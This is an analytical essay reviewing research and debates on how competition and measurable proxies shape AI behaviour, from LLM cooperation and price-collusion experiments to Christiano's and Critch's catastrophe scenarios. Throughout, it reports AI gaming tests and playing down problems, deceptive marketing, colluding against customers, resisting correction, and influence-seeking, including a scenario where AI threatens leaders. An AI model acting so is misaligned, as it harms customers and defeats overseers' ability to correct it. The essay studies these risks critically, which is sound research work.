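Experiments can show whether AI agents cooperate when they could gain by cheating. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played alongside classic strategies, such as copying an opponent's last move. It describes almost 32,000 decisions, each with the model's stated reason. The chance that a match ended after any given round was 10 or 25 per cent in the main tournaments and 75 per cent in a stress test. This means that $w$, the chance of another round in the rule for direct reciprocity, was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Such tournaments can show which existing models would spread, but they can't change the dispositions that developers trained into them.

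Aron Vallinder, an independent researcher, and Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind tested indirect reciprocity in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents played a donor game. Each started with 10 units and alternated between giving and receiving, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, so nobody could return a favour directly. But the donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them, and this continued for ten generations.

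If everyone always gave everything away, agents would finish a game with 30,720 units on average. The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of three models, all long superseded. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose sharply in three of the five runs. With GPT-4o, average wealth fell slightly in all five. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved before collapsing.

Average donations started at 50 to 54 per cent in the runs where Claude succeeded, and at 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs enough initial generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection, although five runs is a very small sample for locating a threshold.

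Donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Punishment often sustains cooperation among people. Being able to punish seemed to help the Claude agents, which did so in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. The Gemini agents punished in about 14 per cent and became much poorer. So a mechanism that supports cooperation in one population can damage another under the same rules.

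Selection may not fully explain the cooperation in the Claude runs. In the most successful one, the survivors were more generous than the agents they replaced in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. This corresponds to the first term of the Price equation, which measures selection. But new Claude agents were also frequently more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. That belongs in the second term, which covers changes between an original and its copies. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out a bias of this second kind as the explanation.

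Any such bias would come from the models' training. All three models played the same game under the same survival rule but moved in different directions, so the rule alone can't have determined the result. The experiment shows that some populations of language models could develop cooperative norms and others could not. It is much weaker evidence about whether competition between AI systems generally rewards cooperation. Every member of these societies was an AI agent, so the experiment didn't test how such agents would treat people.

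### When cooperation harms outsiders

Vallinder and Hughes note that we would not want AI agents to cooperate in everything. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many AI agents had coordinated in an unauthorised attack. Researchers have studied price-fixing, a less dramatic case, in more detail, and the agents involved may be serving their owners well.

Sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high through direct reciprocity. Each would gain by undercutting the other today, but holds back because this could start a price war. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can sustain such prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. Later experiments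 with language models also produced prices above the competitive level.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices depended heavily on how much the agents valued the future. Two patient agents running the same commercial model set prices 57 per cent above the benchmark, and two running DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, set them 22 per cent above it. Short-sighted agents running the commercial model set prices 29 per cent below the benchmark. This roughly fits the rule for direct reciprocity, since the threat of future punishment has little effect on an agent that ignores the future.

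Pairing a large model with a small one did not prevent high prices. The larger agent could settle just below its rival's price, and in one case its stated reason was to avoid a price war. Instructions had more effect. Two patient agents explicitly prompted not to collude set prices 29 per cent below the benchmark. That is encouraging, but the owner of a pricing agent both writes its prompt and profits from collusion.

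Agents might charge high prices because they punish each other for price cuts, or because they have misunderstood the market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) makes this distinction and argues that a cartel requires each agent to respond to undercutting with price cuts large enough to make it unprofitable. Observed prices can't show whether an agent would do this, so researchers need to examine how agents respond when they are undercut.

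The distinction affects which remedy regulators should choose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* uses an economic model by Harrington, which assumes a cartel that risks detection. In that model, a fixed fine has no effect on the price the cartel eventually settles on, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. But if the agents have only misread the market, there is no cartel agreement to deter, and correcting the mistake would be a better remedy.

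The word "selfish" doesn't distinguish between those an agent helps and those it harms. In these experiments, the agents help each other and their owners make money by charging customers more. Making every AI do what its user wants could therefore fail to reduce this harm, or even increase it. But the agents arrived at high prices by learning or reasoning, so the experiments don't show that competition would make colluding agents more common. Competition might make them rarer, since a newcomer who undercuts a cartel can take its customers.

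### Selection without training

To isolate selection, an experiment has to rule out other explanations for a change in behaviour. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) came close in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They had populations of twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiply and subtract five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before its task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The same model wrote the new agent's prompt by revising that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

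In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they produced and had to use no more than 100 to break even. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and weren't told about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy, so they couldn't scheme to exploit the rules.

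Pilgrim and colleagues added a third condition, in which they removed two agents at random each round and also chose the parents at random. This is the control that Vallinder and Hughes lacked. Any change in behaviour in this condition must come from chance or from the way the model rewrites prompts.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
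| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose considerably even under random replacement, apparently because the model tended to rewrite prompts in ways that encouraged longer working. This rise was not statistically significant with ten runs in each condition, but it is still a reason not to credit selection with the whole increase from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market. The result in the token market is more striking because selection there reversed the tendency towards longer working. In eight of the token market's ten runs, the entire final population descended from a single founder.

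The agents in the token market became nearly useless to anyone who wanted a correct answer, although the market did not reward wrong answers. Models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so charging for text also selected against accuracy. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it, since the agents spread while giving customers little of value. This behaviour emerged although no agent pursued its own interests and the model's weights did not change.

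Boudry and Friederich would also expect this result. The same model became accurate when the market rewarded accuracy and inaccurate when it didn't, so the selection pressure determined which trait spread. Vallinder and Hughes found that different models produced very different results under the same survival rule. Pilgrim and colleagues found that changing the rule also made a large difference, even with the same model. Developers can therefore influence the outcome by training a model to be cooperative, but they can't guarantee it once other people decide which versions to copy.

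The token market was artificial in one important respect, since agents could be paid for wrong answers indefinitely. A firm buying arithmetic would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong and switch suppliers. Related experiments with more realistic tasks suggest that harmful traits can still be profitable when buyers can't easily check what they are getting. Pilgrim and colleagues cite one in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Those agents rewrote their own instructions, so they adapted individually rather than evolving as a population.

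Most companies that use AI have to pay for tokens or limit them, so some pressure towards cheap answers already exists outside the laboratory. Where customers verify the work, this pressure should mainly remove waste. Pilgrim and colleagues are more concerned about work that customers cannot verify or rarely do verify. There, a careless system can stay in use because it saves money, and its users may keep copying it because cost is the only part of its performance they measure.

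## What happens when institutions optimise measurable proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they care about. A firm that measures only cost, and so keeps whichever AI system is cheapest, is using cost as a proxy. Nearly every institution does this to some extent. Police forces count reported crimes, companies count profits and universities count publications. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how AI could turn this habit into a catastrophe. In Part I, society gets better at hitting measurable targets while the things it can't measure decline. In Part II, training produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano presents both as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

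### Getting what you measure

Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes. If she wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, she can't quickly test which conversation succeeded, so she has to understand the question herself. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their control over resources.

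Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are not. In his scenario, this looks like progress at first. Later, the easiest way to improve a metric is no longer the way people intended. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors still own shares in very profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded.

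People notice some of this and respond with better measures and new restrictions. But as society becomes more complicated, people can no longer work out how to fix the measures by reasoning, so they use trial and error for that too, aimed at some other measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while and the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Eventually human values are just one fairly weak influence on the future among others.

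None of the AI systems in this story has to want power. The policing system hides complaints because its target is a low number of complaints. In the comments under the essay, Christiano says he doesn't expect this process alone to kill people. He thinks developers could probably train AI systems to avoid actions whose results would look bad to people on video, and that the videos would still look fine after people had lost control. Part I therefore describes a path to disempowerment, and an argument that AI would cause extinction would need further premises.

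### Patterns that seek influence

In Part II of "What failure looks like", Christiano argues that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training searches through a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to be trusted with more responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries that they'd be common, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But training changes a system gradually, so it might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

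Influence-seeking behaviour would be hard to remove once it appeared. Developers who gave more responsibility to systems that seemed nice would be rewarding the appearance of niceness, so influence-seekers would behave well for as long as that helped them. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, so many automated systems might fail together that people couldn't recover, and the influence-seekers would have no reason to keep cooperating.

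One reader objected that the most influential systems would police one another, since they would have the most to lose from such a collapse. The reader compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups at once but don't. Another reader answered with China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. The objection seems strongest while each system is about as powerful as a company, since a rogue company would still face many others with an interest in stopping it.

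This is the agentic chain again. Selection explains where the misaligned agents come from, but the argument still needs them.

Some recent evidence supports a weaker version of the pattern. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. It calls the motivation behind this "fitness-seeking" and describes today's version as still somewhat incoherent. Cheating to pass a test is very different from wanting influence after the test is over, but it shows that training can reward scoring well at the expense of doing the task.

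### When a proxy stops helping

Part I has to explain why pursuing a proxy would do harm, since it might only do less good than pursuing the real goal. Suppose an institution divides a budget of 10 between a measured output $q$ and an unmeasured good $m$, and welfare is $\sqrt q + \sqrt m$, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. A hospital, for instance, might divide its staff's time between operations, which it counts and reports, and conversations with frightened patients, which it doesn't.

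| Measured output $q$ | Unmeasured good $m$ | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Raising $q$ from 3 to 5 improves welfare. At 7, welfare is back to its original level, and at 10 it is more than a quarter below that level. Measured output rises throughout, so a manager who looked only at $q$ would see steady improvement. Her early experience would support this view, because the first increases did raise welfare.

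Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a much more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of them. Increasing any attribute raises the person's utility $U$ but also uses more of a scarce resource, and a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ defines which states $s$ are possible. The robot keeps raising the value of its objective until it reaches the highest attainable value, or indefinitely if there is none.

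The theorem requires the set of possible states that are at least as good as some level $u$,

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s) \ge u\,\},$$

to be compact for every $u$. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The theorem also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below $u$, however low we set $u$.

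The proof starts from the state where the robot's objective is highest among all possible states with utility of at least $u$. From there, the robot can still take a little from an omitted attribute and use the resources to increase one that its objective includes. This raises its score, so the highest score must lie at a state with utility below $u$. A more capable robot has the same problem, because it also reaches the high scores.

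In the hospital example, welfare can't fall below 3.16, because $m$ can't go below zero and the patients who get their operations still benefit. If welfare is instead $\ln q + \ln m$, it falls without limit as $m$ approaches zero. It is 2.20 when $m$ is 1, about −0.01 when $m$ is 0.1, and −4.61 when $m$ is 0.001. Logarithms suit goods that people can't do without, such as drinking water, while square roots suit goods whose complete loss would be sad but bearable. We can't learn from the theorem which kind of good an institution is neglecting, so the theorem alone doesn't show that bad proxies lead to catastrophe.

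The result also depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that the robot never stops optimising, whereas a real institution may run out of money, lose interest or face a lawsuit. The second is that the person never changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop the second assumption later in the paper and get very different results.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models on a common proxy, audience approval. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, chose between them. The researchers then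 trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

The trained models won slightly more than half of their contests against their earlier versions. After text-feedback training, Llama won 55.9 per cent of the sales contests and Qwen won 50.5 per cent. In elections, Llama won 54.9 per cent and Qwen 53.0 per cent, and on social media, Llama won 52.4 per cent and Qwen 57.5 per cent. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

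GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after text-feedback training.

| Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 to 1.27 | 2.28 to 2.60 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 to 7.23 | 5.08 to 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 to 29.87 | 23.02 to 24.97 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 to 4.79 | 7.78 to 5.53 |
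| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 to 1.86 | 0.98 to 1.37 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's headline figures are relative increases from low starting points, so they look more dramatic than the absolute changes in its table. For example, the 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation is an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts. Some of the headline figures also pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales came from training Llama on winning messages alone, while the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing came from training it with text feedback.

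It's also unclear how much of the harm resulted from competition. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by about 40 per cent in relative terms, but its sales barely increased, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it traded honesty for sales. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Comparing models before and after training can't separate the effect of the audience's taste from the effect of further training on the model's own writing. A control that picked winners at random, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, would help. I think the safest conclusion is that training models for audience approval doesn't ensure they stay honest, and sometimes makes them less honest.

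Later experiments suggest that competition can lead models to act dishonestly without any such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The instructions told each agent to run its business profitably and neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The main classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of the 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. The odds of an agent sending such an email were 65 per cent higher after it had received one and 58 per cent higher when it was short of stock. But models that earned more when running a business alone were no more likely to send misaligned emails, so the study gives little reason to think that selecting the most capable businesses would select the most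 dishonest ones.

More deception doesn't always bring more success. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes simulations in which language models bid against each other for contracts. The models were often deceptive by default, and more so when explicitly permitted to deceive. With permission, GPT-5's score for the density of deception in its bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The added deception didn't improve win rates. If buyers react this way outside simulations, competition would favour a moderate amount of lying, which might also be harder to catch.

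### Replacing bad proxies

The obvious reply to Christiano is that people notice when a measure has gone bad and replace it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this reply in a comment on the essay, saying he somewhat expected Part I to be solved by default because people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought a world where people had only partial control would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo problems such as feeds that manipulate users into clicking. If they had already lost the power to do that, he thought they would soon lose nearly all control.

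Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this reply some mathematical support. They let the person change the robot's objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the hospital example with $q$ at 3, a little more spending on $q$ adds welfare at about 0.29 per unit, compared with 0.19 for $m$, so $q$ is a good target at first. The two rates are equal when $q$ reaches 5, and a manager who stops there gets the proxy's benefit without the harm.

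The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its objective. It must also be efficient, meaning that whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes towards the ones in its objective. A robot that might destroy things without any such gain could do unlimited damage before the first review, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

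**Slow feedback.** Suppose the manager reviews the hospital once a year. If $q$ rises by 2 a year, she finds it at 5 and can stop. If it rises by 5 a year, she finds it at 8, and welfare is lower than when she started. She can still reverse the change unless it has done permanent damage, such as driving away the staff who knew how to talk to patients. Correction therefore fails when the harm happens before the next review and is hard to undo.

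Rapid change can also make a problem easier to notice. Clarke (2020) suggests in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* that people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. He still suspects that rapid change is worse on balance, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

**Captured measures.** A review is useful only if the manager can find out what is happening to $m$. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, shows how staff can corrupt the numbers. Its figures affected officers' promotion and pay. Citing a podcast, Clarke says that reported crime in New York fell by 80 per cent in one year's figures, while officers put the real fall at about 40 per cent. If the officers were right, the measure exaggerated a real improvement. The misreporting eventually came to light.

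Clarke thinks AI systems that tamper with measurements may be harder to catch because they are hard to interpret. Shah disagreed in the comments. He thought machine learning systems were much easier to interpret than the people they would replace, though a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to interpret than the institution. People can learn a lot by asking a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page. It is less obvious whom to ask about a feed, or whether an AI system trained to please people would answer truthfully.

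Even a manager who knows a measure is bad may be unable to replace it if rivals keep using it. Clarke gives the example of a police chief who realises that her department's crime-prediction software is biased. If she drops it, reported crime may rise, and her career will suffer. Shah questioned the example, since it isn't clear that people would prefer more crime and human bias to less crime and algorithmic bias. Either way, the chief's career gives her a reason to keep the software. Clarke compares this to Māori tribes in New Zealand, who had good reason to trade land for guns because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars against tribes that had them. Together, the sales helped British settlers gain control of the country.

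In an experiment with AI sellers, competition weakened a safeguard against deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares simulated marketplaces that had only reputation scores with others that also had warrants, a form of guarantee. The warrants reduced deception almost to zero when the platform put pressure on sellers through fees or when sellers were in financial distress. In a price war, however, sellers deceived buyers about as much with warrants as without them. Even then, sellers made more profit and buyers were better off with the warrants.

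Because one platform sets the rules for all its sellers, it can correct a proxy without any seller having to change before its competitors do. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) recommends changing these rules, arguing that most research on dishonest AI agents either diagnoses the problem or edits the model. This would solve the problem between sellers, but a platform that competes with others might still lose business by imposing strict rules, which puts its owner in the same position as the police chief.

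Clarke lists other obstacles, including powerful people who profit from the old measure, honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong, and dependence on the AI systems. He also thinks the AI systems might oppose correction, because a new target would lower their scores on the old one. Shah considered dependence and opposition the most important reasons to expect people to get stuck. But if opposition is the main reason, Part I is no longer a purely structural argument, because an AI system that resists having its target changed is already doing part of what the agentic chain predicts.

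### Whose objective is wrong

Part I is still a story about goal misspecification, and Christiano would agree. He later wrote a more detailed version, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which he made alignment harder and society more competent than he expects. He regards every machine in that story as misaligned, because a machine that was trying to help people would have warned them about what was happening.

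A hospital's AI system might maximise the number of operations because its engineers do not know how to specify good care, in which case progress in alignment would help. Or the system may be doing exactly what the hospital's director wants, because the hospital's funding depends on the number of operations. The mistake is then in the funding rule, and a more obedient system would follow that rule more effectively.

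The token market that Pilgrim and colleagues studied had the same kind of mistake in an extreme form. Its payment rule reduced accuracy even though the agents had no reward function to exploit.

Economists studied this kind of problem long before modern AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares the design of AI objectives with the principal–agent problem, in which, for example, an employer sets incentives for a worker whose actions she can't fully observe. The comparison makes the story more believable, because bad incentives are familiar, but also less alarming, because societies have survived many of them. For the problem to become a catastrophe, AI would have to make institutions much better at pursuing their measures without improving people's ability to correct them by as much.

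So the story moves misspecification from the AI system to the institution only when the institution's own incentives are wrong. An engineer who discovers a mistake in a system's objective usually wants to fix it, but the people who discover a mistake in a funding rule may benefit from it, and in a market there may be no single person who could change the rule. Clarke worries that Part I could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment, but he doesn't develop the argument. Christiano and Critch disagree about how far aligned systems would protect people from competition. An honest AI adviser could tell the hospital's director exactly how her patients were suffering, but she would still need a way to pay for their care.

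## Competitive pressure that continues whoever carries it out

A funding rule that rewards the number of operations would keep pushing a hospital in the same direction even if its director replaced her AI system or resigned. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, March 2021) describes processes like this one, which continue even when the people, companies or machines in them change, and its simplest example involves neither AI nor competition.

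### A walk to a restaurant

A group of people is walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic, because it doesn't much matter who does what. The people at the front choose the route and the others follow, but they can swap places several times and still end up at the same restaurant.

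Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects the process when it goes off course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. On the walk, the loop is the stragglers' habit of catching up. In a market, it is competitive pressure. A firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses business until it speeds up or closes. Nobody has to design this loop or want its results. Critch avoids calling the process an agent because he thinks that would confuse more than it would help.

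Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept and comments as tkgilbert, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. In some settings, the relationship between producers and consumers explains the major decisions better than facts about particular firms. To predict what such a market will do, you would ask whether it has monopolies, unions, or regulators captured by companies before asking who runs any one company.

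A process like this can also be good for people. Critch supports Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to supply regulatory solutions to AI risks, which he sees as an attempt to start a robust process that protects society.

### Three versions of the Production Web

In version 1a of Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it supervise their staff directly, and it soon replaces many managers, including some chief executives. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other until they need nothing from outside their network, the "production web". One of these companies develops a version of the software that can do engineering. Within a few years nearly all the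 human workers have left, with very generous retirement packages.

Goods become plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. Lawsuits fail because the courts judge harm by its effect on consumers, who benefit from the low prices. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then people depend on them for basic needs and their facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies then use up the resources people need to live.

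| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Companies bypass them | Companies bypass them | Some banks automate and keep up |
| Regulators | Lose the paper trail | Lose the paper trail | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies |
| Attempts at a shutdown | None until too late | None until too late | Governments find they would have to fight a civil war |
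| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

In all three versions, the companies that automate gain an advantage, the others follow or shrink, and human control declines. Human-run banks lose their customers in 1a, but some survive in 1c by automating. If an analyst applied the Price equation, treating each bank as a unit, the decline of human banking would be mostly selection in 1a and partly redesign in 1c. Critch claims that the end result is the same.

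The shared ending is not evidence for that claim, because Critch chose which details to vary. A harder test would be to look for a change that stops the process. In 1c, countries with loose rules boom, and the strict ones have to follow or lose significance. If the large economies all refused to trade with companies that broke a common rule, a company would gain much less by moving to a lax country.

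A later reviewer of the post found a similar weakness in nearly all its scenarios. Critch assumes that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, but big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. The reviewer expected that further work on the scenarios could address most of these factors. The reviewer also called the post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, because it showed that catastrophe doesn't require one agent to take over the world.

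Critch also wrote a fast version, 1d, in which events take only a year or two. The companies are programs that broker deals in a digital currency. They run anonymous news sites that leak selected facts to make firms more willing to deal with them, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to prevent opposition. When they negotiate nuclear disarmament, lethal drones visit some of the national leaders "to encourage their compliance". The ending is again the same. But programs that manipulate the public and threaten heads of state are seeking power in the ordinary sense, so version 1d is a poor example of a structural chain, even though it starts with competition.

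### Stopping one system or all of them

Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company won't be enough, because others will carry out the same steps. He thinks changing one system or company might even be harder than changing the structure around it. Similarly, it may be easier to persuade a whole group of friends to eat elsewhere than to persuade one of them to skip the restaurant.

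Critch offers two explanations of the ending. One is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. Critch considers the two explanations compatible, like a chemical and a biological description of the same body, but they suggest different remedies. Developers could address the first by giving all the agents a strong aversion to marginalising people, while governments and companies could address the second by reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

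He is surely right about a single system. If one battery company keeps its human managers, its rivals sell more batteries. But aligning every system is a different intervention, just as a group that is good at collecting stragglers still won't reach the restaurant if each walker separately decides to go home. In the comments under the post, Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pressed Critch on what would happen if every AI served its own users well.

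### Where an aligned firm would go wrong

Kosoy argued that the stories describe ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants don't serve their own users' goals. She therefore did not see why the scenarios called for a new kind of technical research.

Christiano asked at what point an aligned firm would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. Such a firm would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to have more to give its shareholders. Competition can explain why firms produce a lot, but not why they would stop handing over the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, an aligned AI should put as much effort into securing them as other machines put into building factories.

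Critch answered that companies that only want to acquire more resources tend to beat those that want something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that a company that cares about people can also invest nearly everything now and spend the returns on people later, so he expected its competitive disadvantage to be tiny.

Another commenter partly answered Christiano by distinguishing a company's share price from its shareholders' interests. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, exploiting customers who also own its shares, or destroying a rival in which the same people have invested. These things can happen without AI, and they don't show that an aligned AI would harm its owners unless "aligned" means trying to raise the share price. An AI that served shareholders as people would count the poisoning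 as a loss.

A large company has thousands of shareholders who want different things, and the share price is one of the few measures that most of them accept. So an AI could satisfy Christiano's standard fairly easily in a family business, but in a public company someone would first have to decide what the owners want. Kosoy agreed that aligning one AI with many users needs further research.

### Why the warning doesn't work

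Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't sit down with the board and explain what was happening. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to stop holding such meetings. In his scenario, the directors at first correct the automated chief executive's course at regular "alignment check-ins". Then they notice that the meetings slow the company down, and tell the chief executive to act without them. It might warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

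So the AI may well warn the board and the board may overrule it. But while directors might accept slightly worse decisions in return for speed, they would be much less likely to continue if the AI forecast that the company's course would kill them. An honest AI that foresaw such an outcome would have to say so, and Shulman argued in the same discussion that governments with such advisers would step in.

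Critch described the AI chief executive in his account as highly but imperfectly aligned, since it keeps the board content given what its competitors are doing. Christiano did not accept that it was aligned at all. He considered an AI a paradigm case of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting further from what they really want, or if it behaves well only when somebody can check.

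Another commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If one team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If the correction takes a large share of the human effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better. Critch's argument depends on check-ins that take people little work but are still too slow for the market, as a two-day review can be.

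### How small errors add up

Part of the dispute was about the word "aligned". Critch thinks it is unsafe to treat alignment as a yes-or-no property, because small imperfections can compound. He pointed out that 1 raised to the power of a million is 1, while 0.9999 raised to the same power is nowhere near 1. It is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, and even a power of 7,000 gives a result below one half. The same compounding explains how Alexander's hundred layers of companies lose sight of the consumer.

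The meaning of the result depends on what 0.9999 measures. If it is the chance that a single decision is acceptable to the owners, the product is the chance that a million decisions are all acceptable, but only if the decisions are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. A million independent decisions would include about 100 bad ones. Suppose instead that every company runs the same model, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has a flaw that spoils all its decisions. The chance that all million are good is then 0.9999. The average number of bad decisions is still 100, but either all million are bad or none are.

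Correlated errors therefore invalidate Critch's calculation, but they are not very reassuring. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how similar agents can fail at the same moment and still appear to a human supervisor to be confirming each other's answers. A firm that replaced its check-ins with a panel of near-identical AI reviewers might overestimate its safety.

Multiplying the chances also makes sense only if one bad decision is enough to cause failure, and companies often survive bad decisions.

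Critch seems to have meant 0.9999 as a degree of alignment, in which case the result depends mainly on whether anyone corrects the errors. For example, suppose alignment starts at 1 and each step preserves 99.99 per cent of what is left, but a check-in after every thousand steps closes half of the gap to 1. Alignment falls to about 0.90 before the first check-in. It eventually settles into a range between about 0.83 just before each check-in and 0.91 just after, and it is still in that range after a million steps. Without check-ins, it would be practically zero by then.

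So compounding is most dangerous once corrections stop, and in Critch's story they stop because boards cancel the check-ins. The arithmetic shows why canceling them would matter so much, but it is no reason to expect boards to do so.

An AI that was nearly right about what its owners wanted might also notice its errors, ask about them, and get closer over time. Critch doubted that many systems would start close enough for this to work, or that "close enough" could be defined without looking at how other parties bargain. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the Production Web would score very badly on any scale, because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care.

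### Whether aligned AIs could strike a bargain

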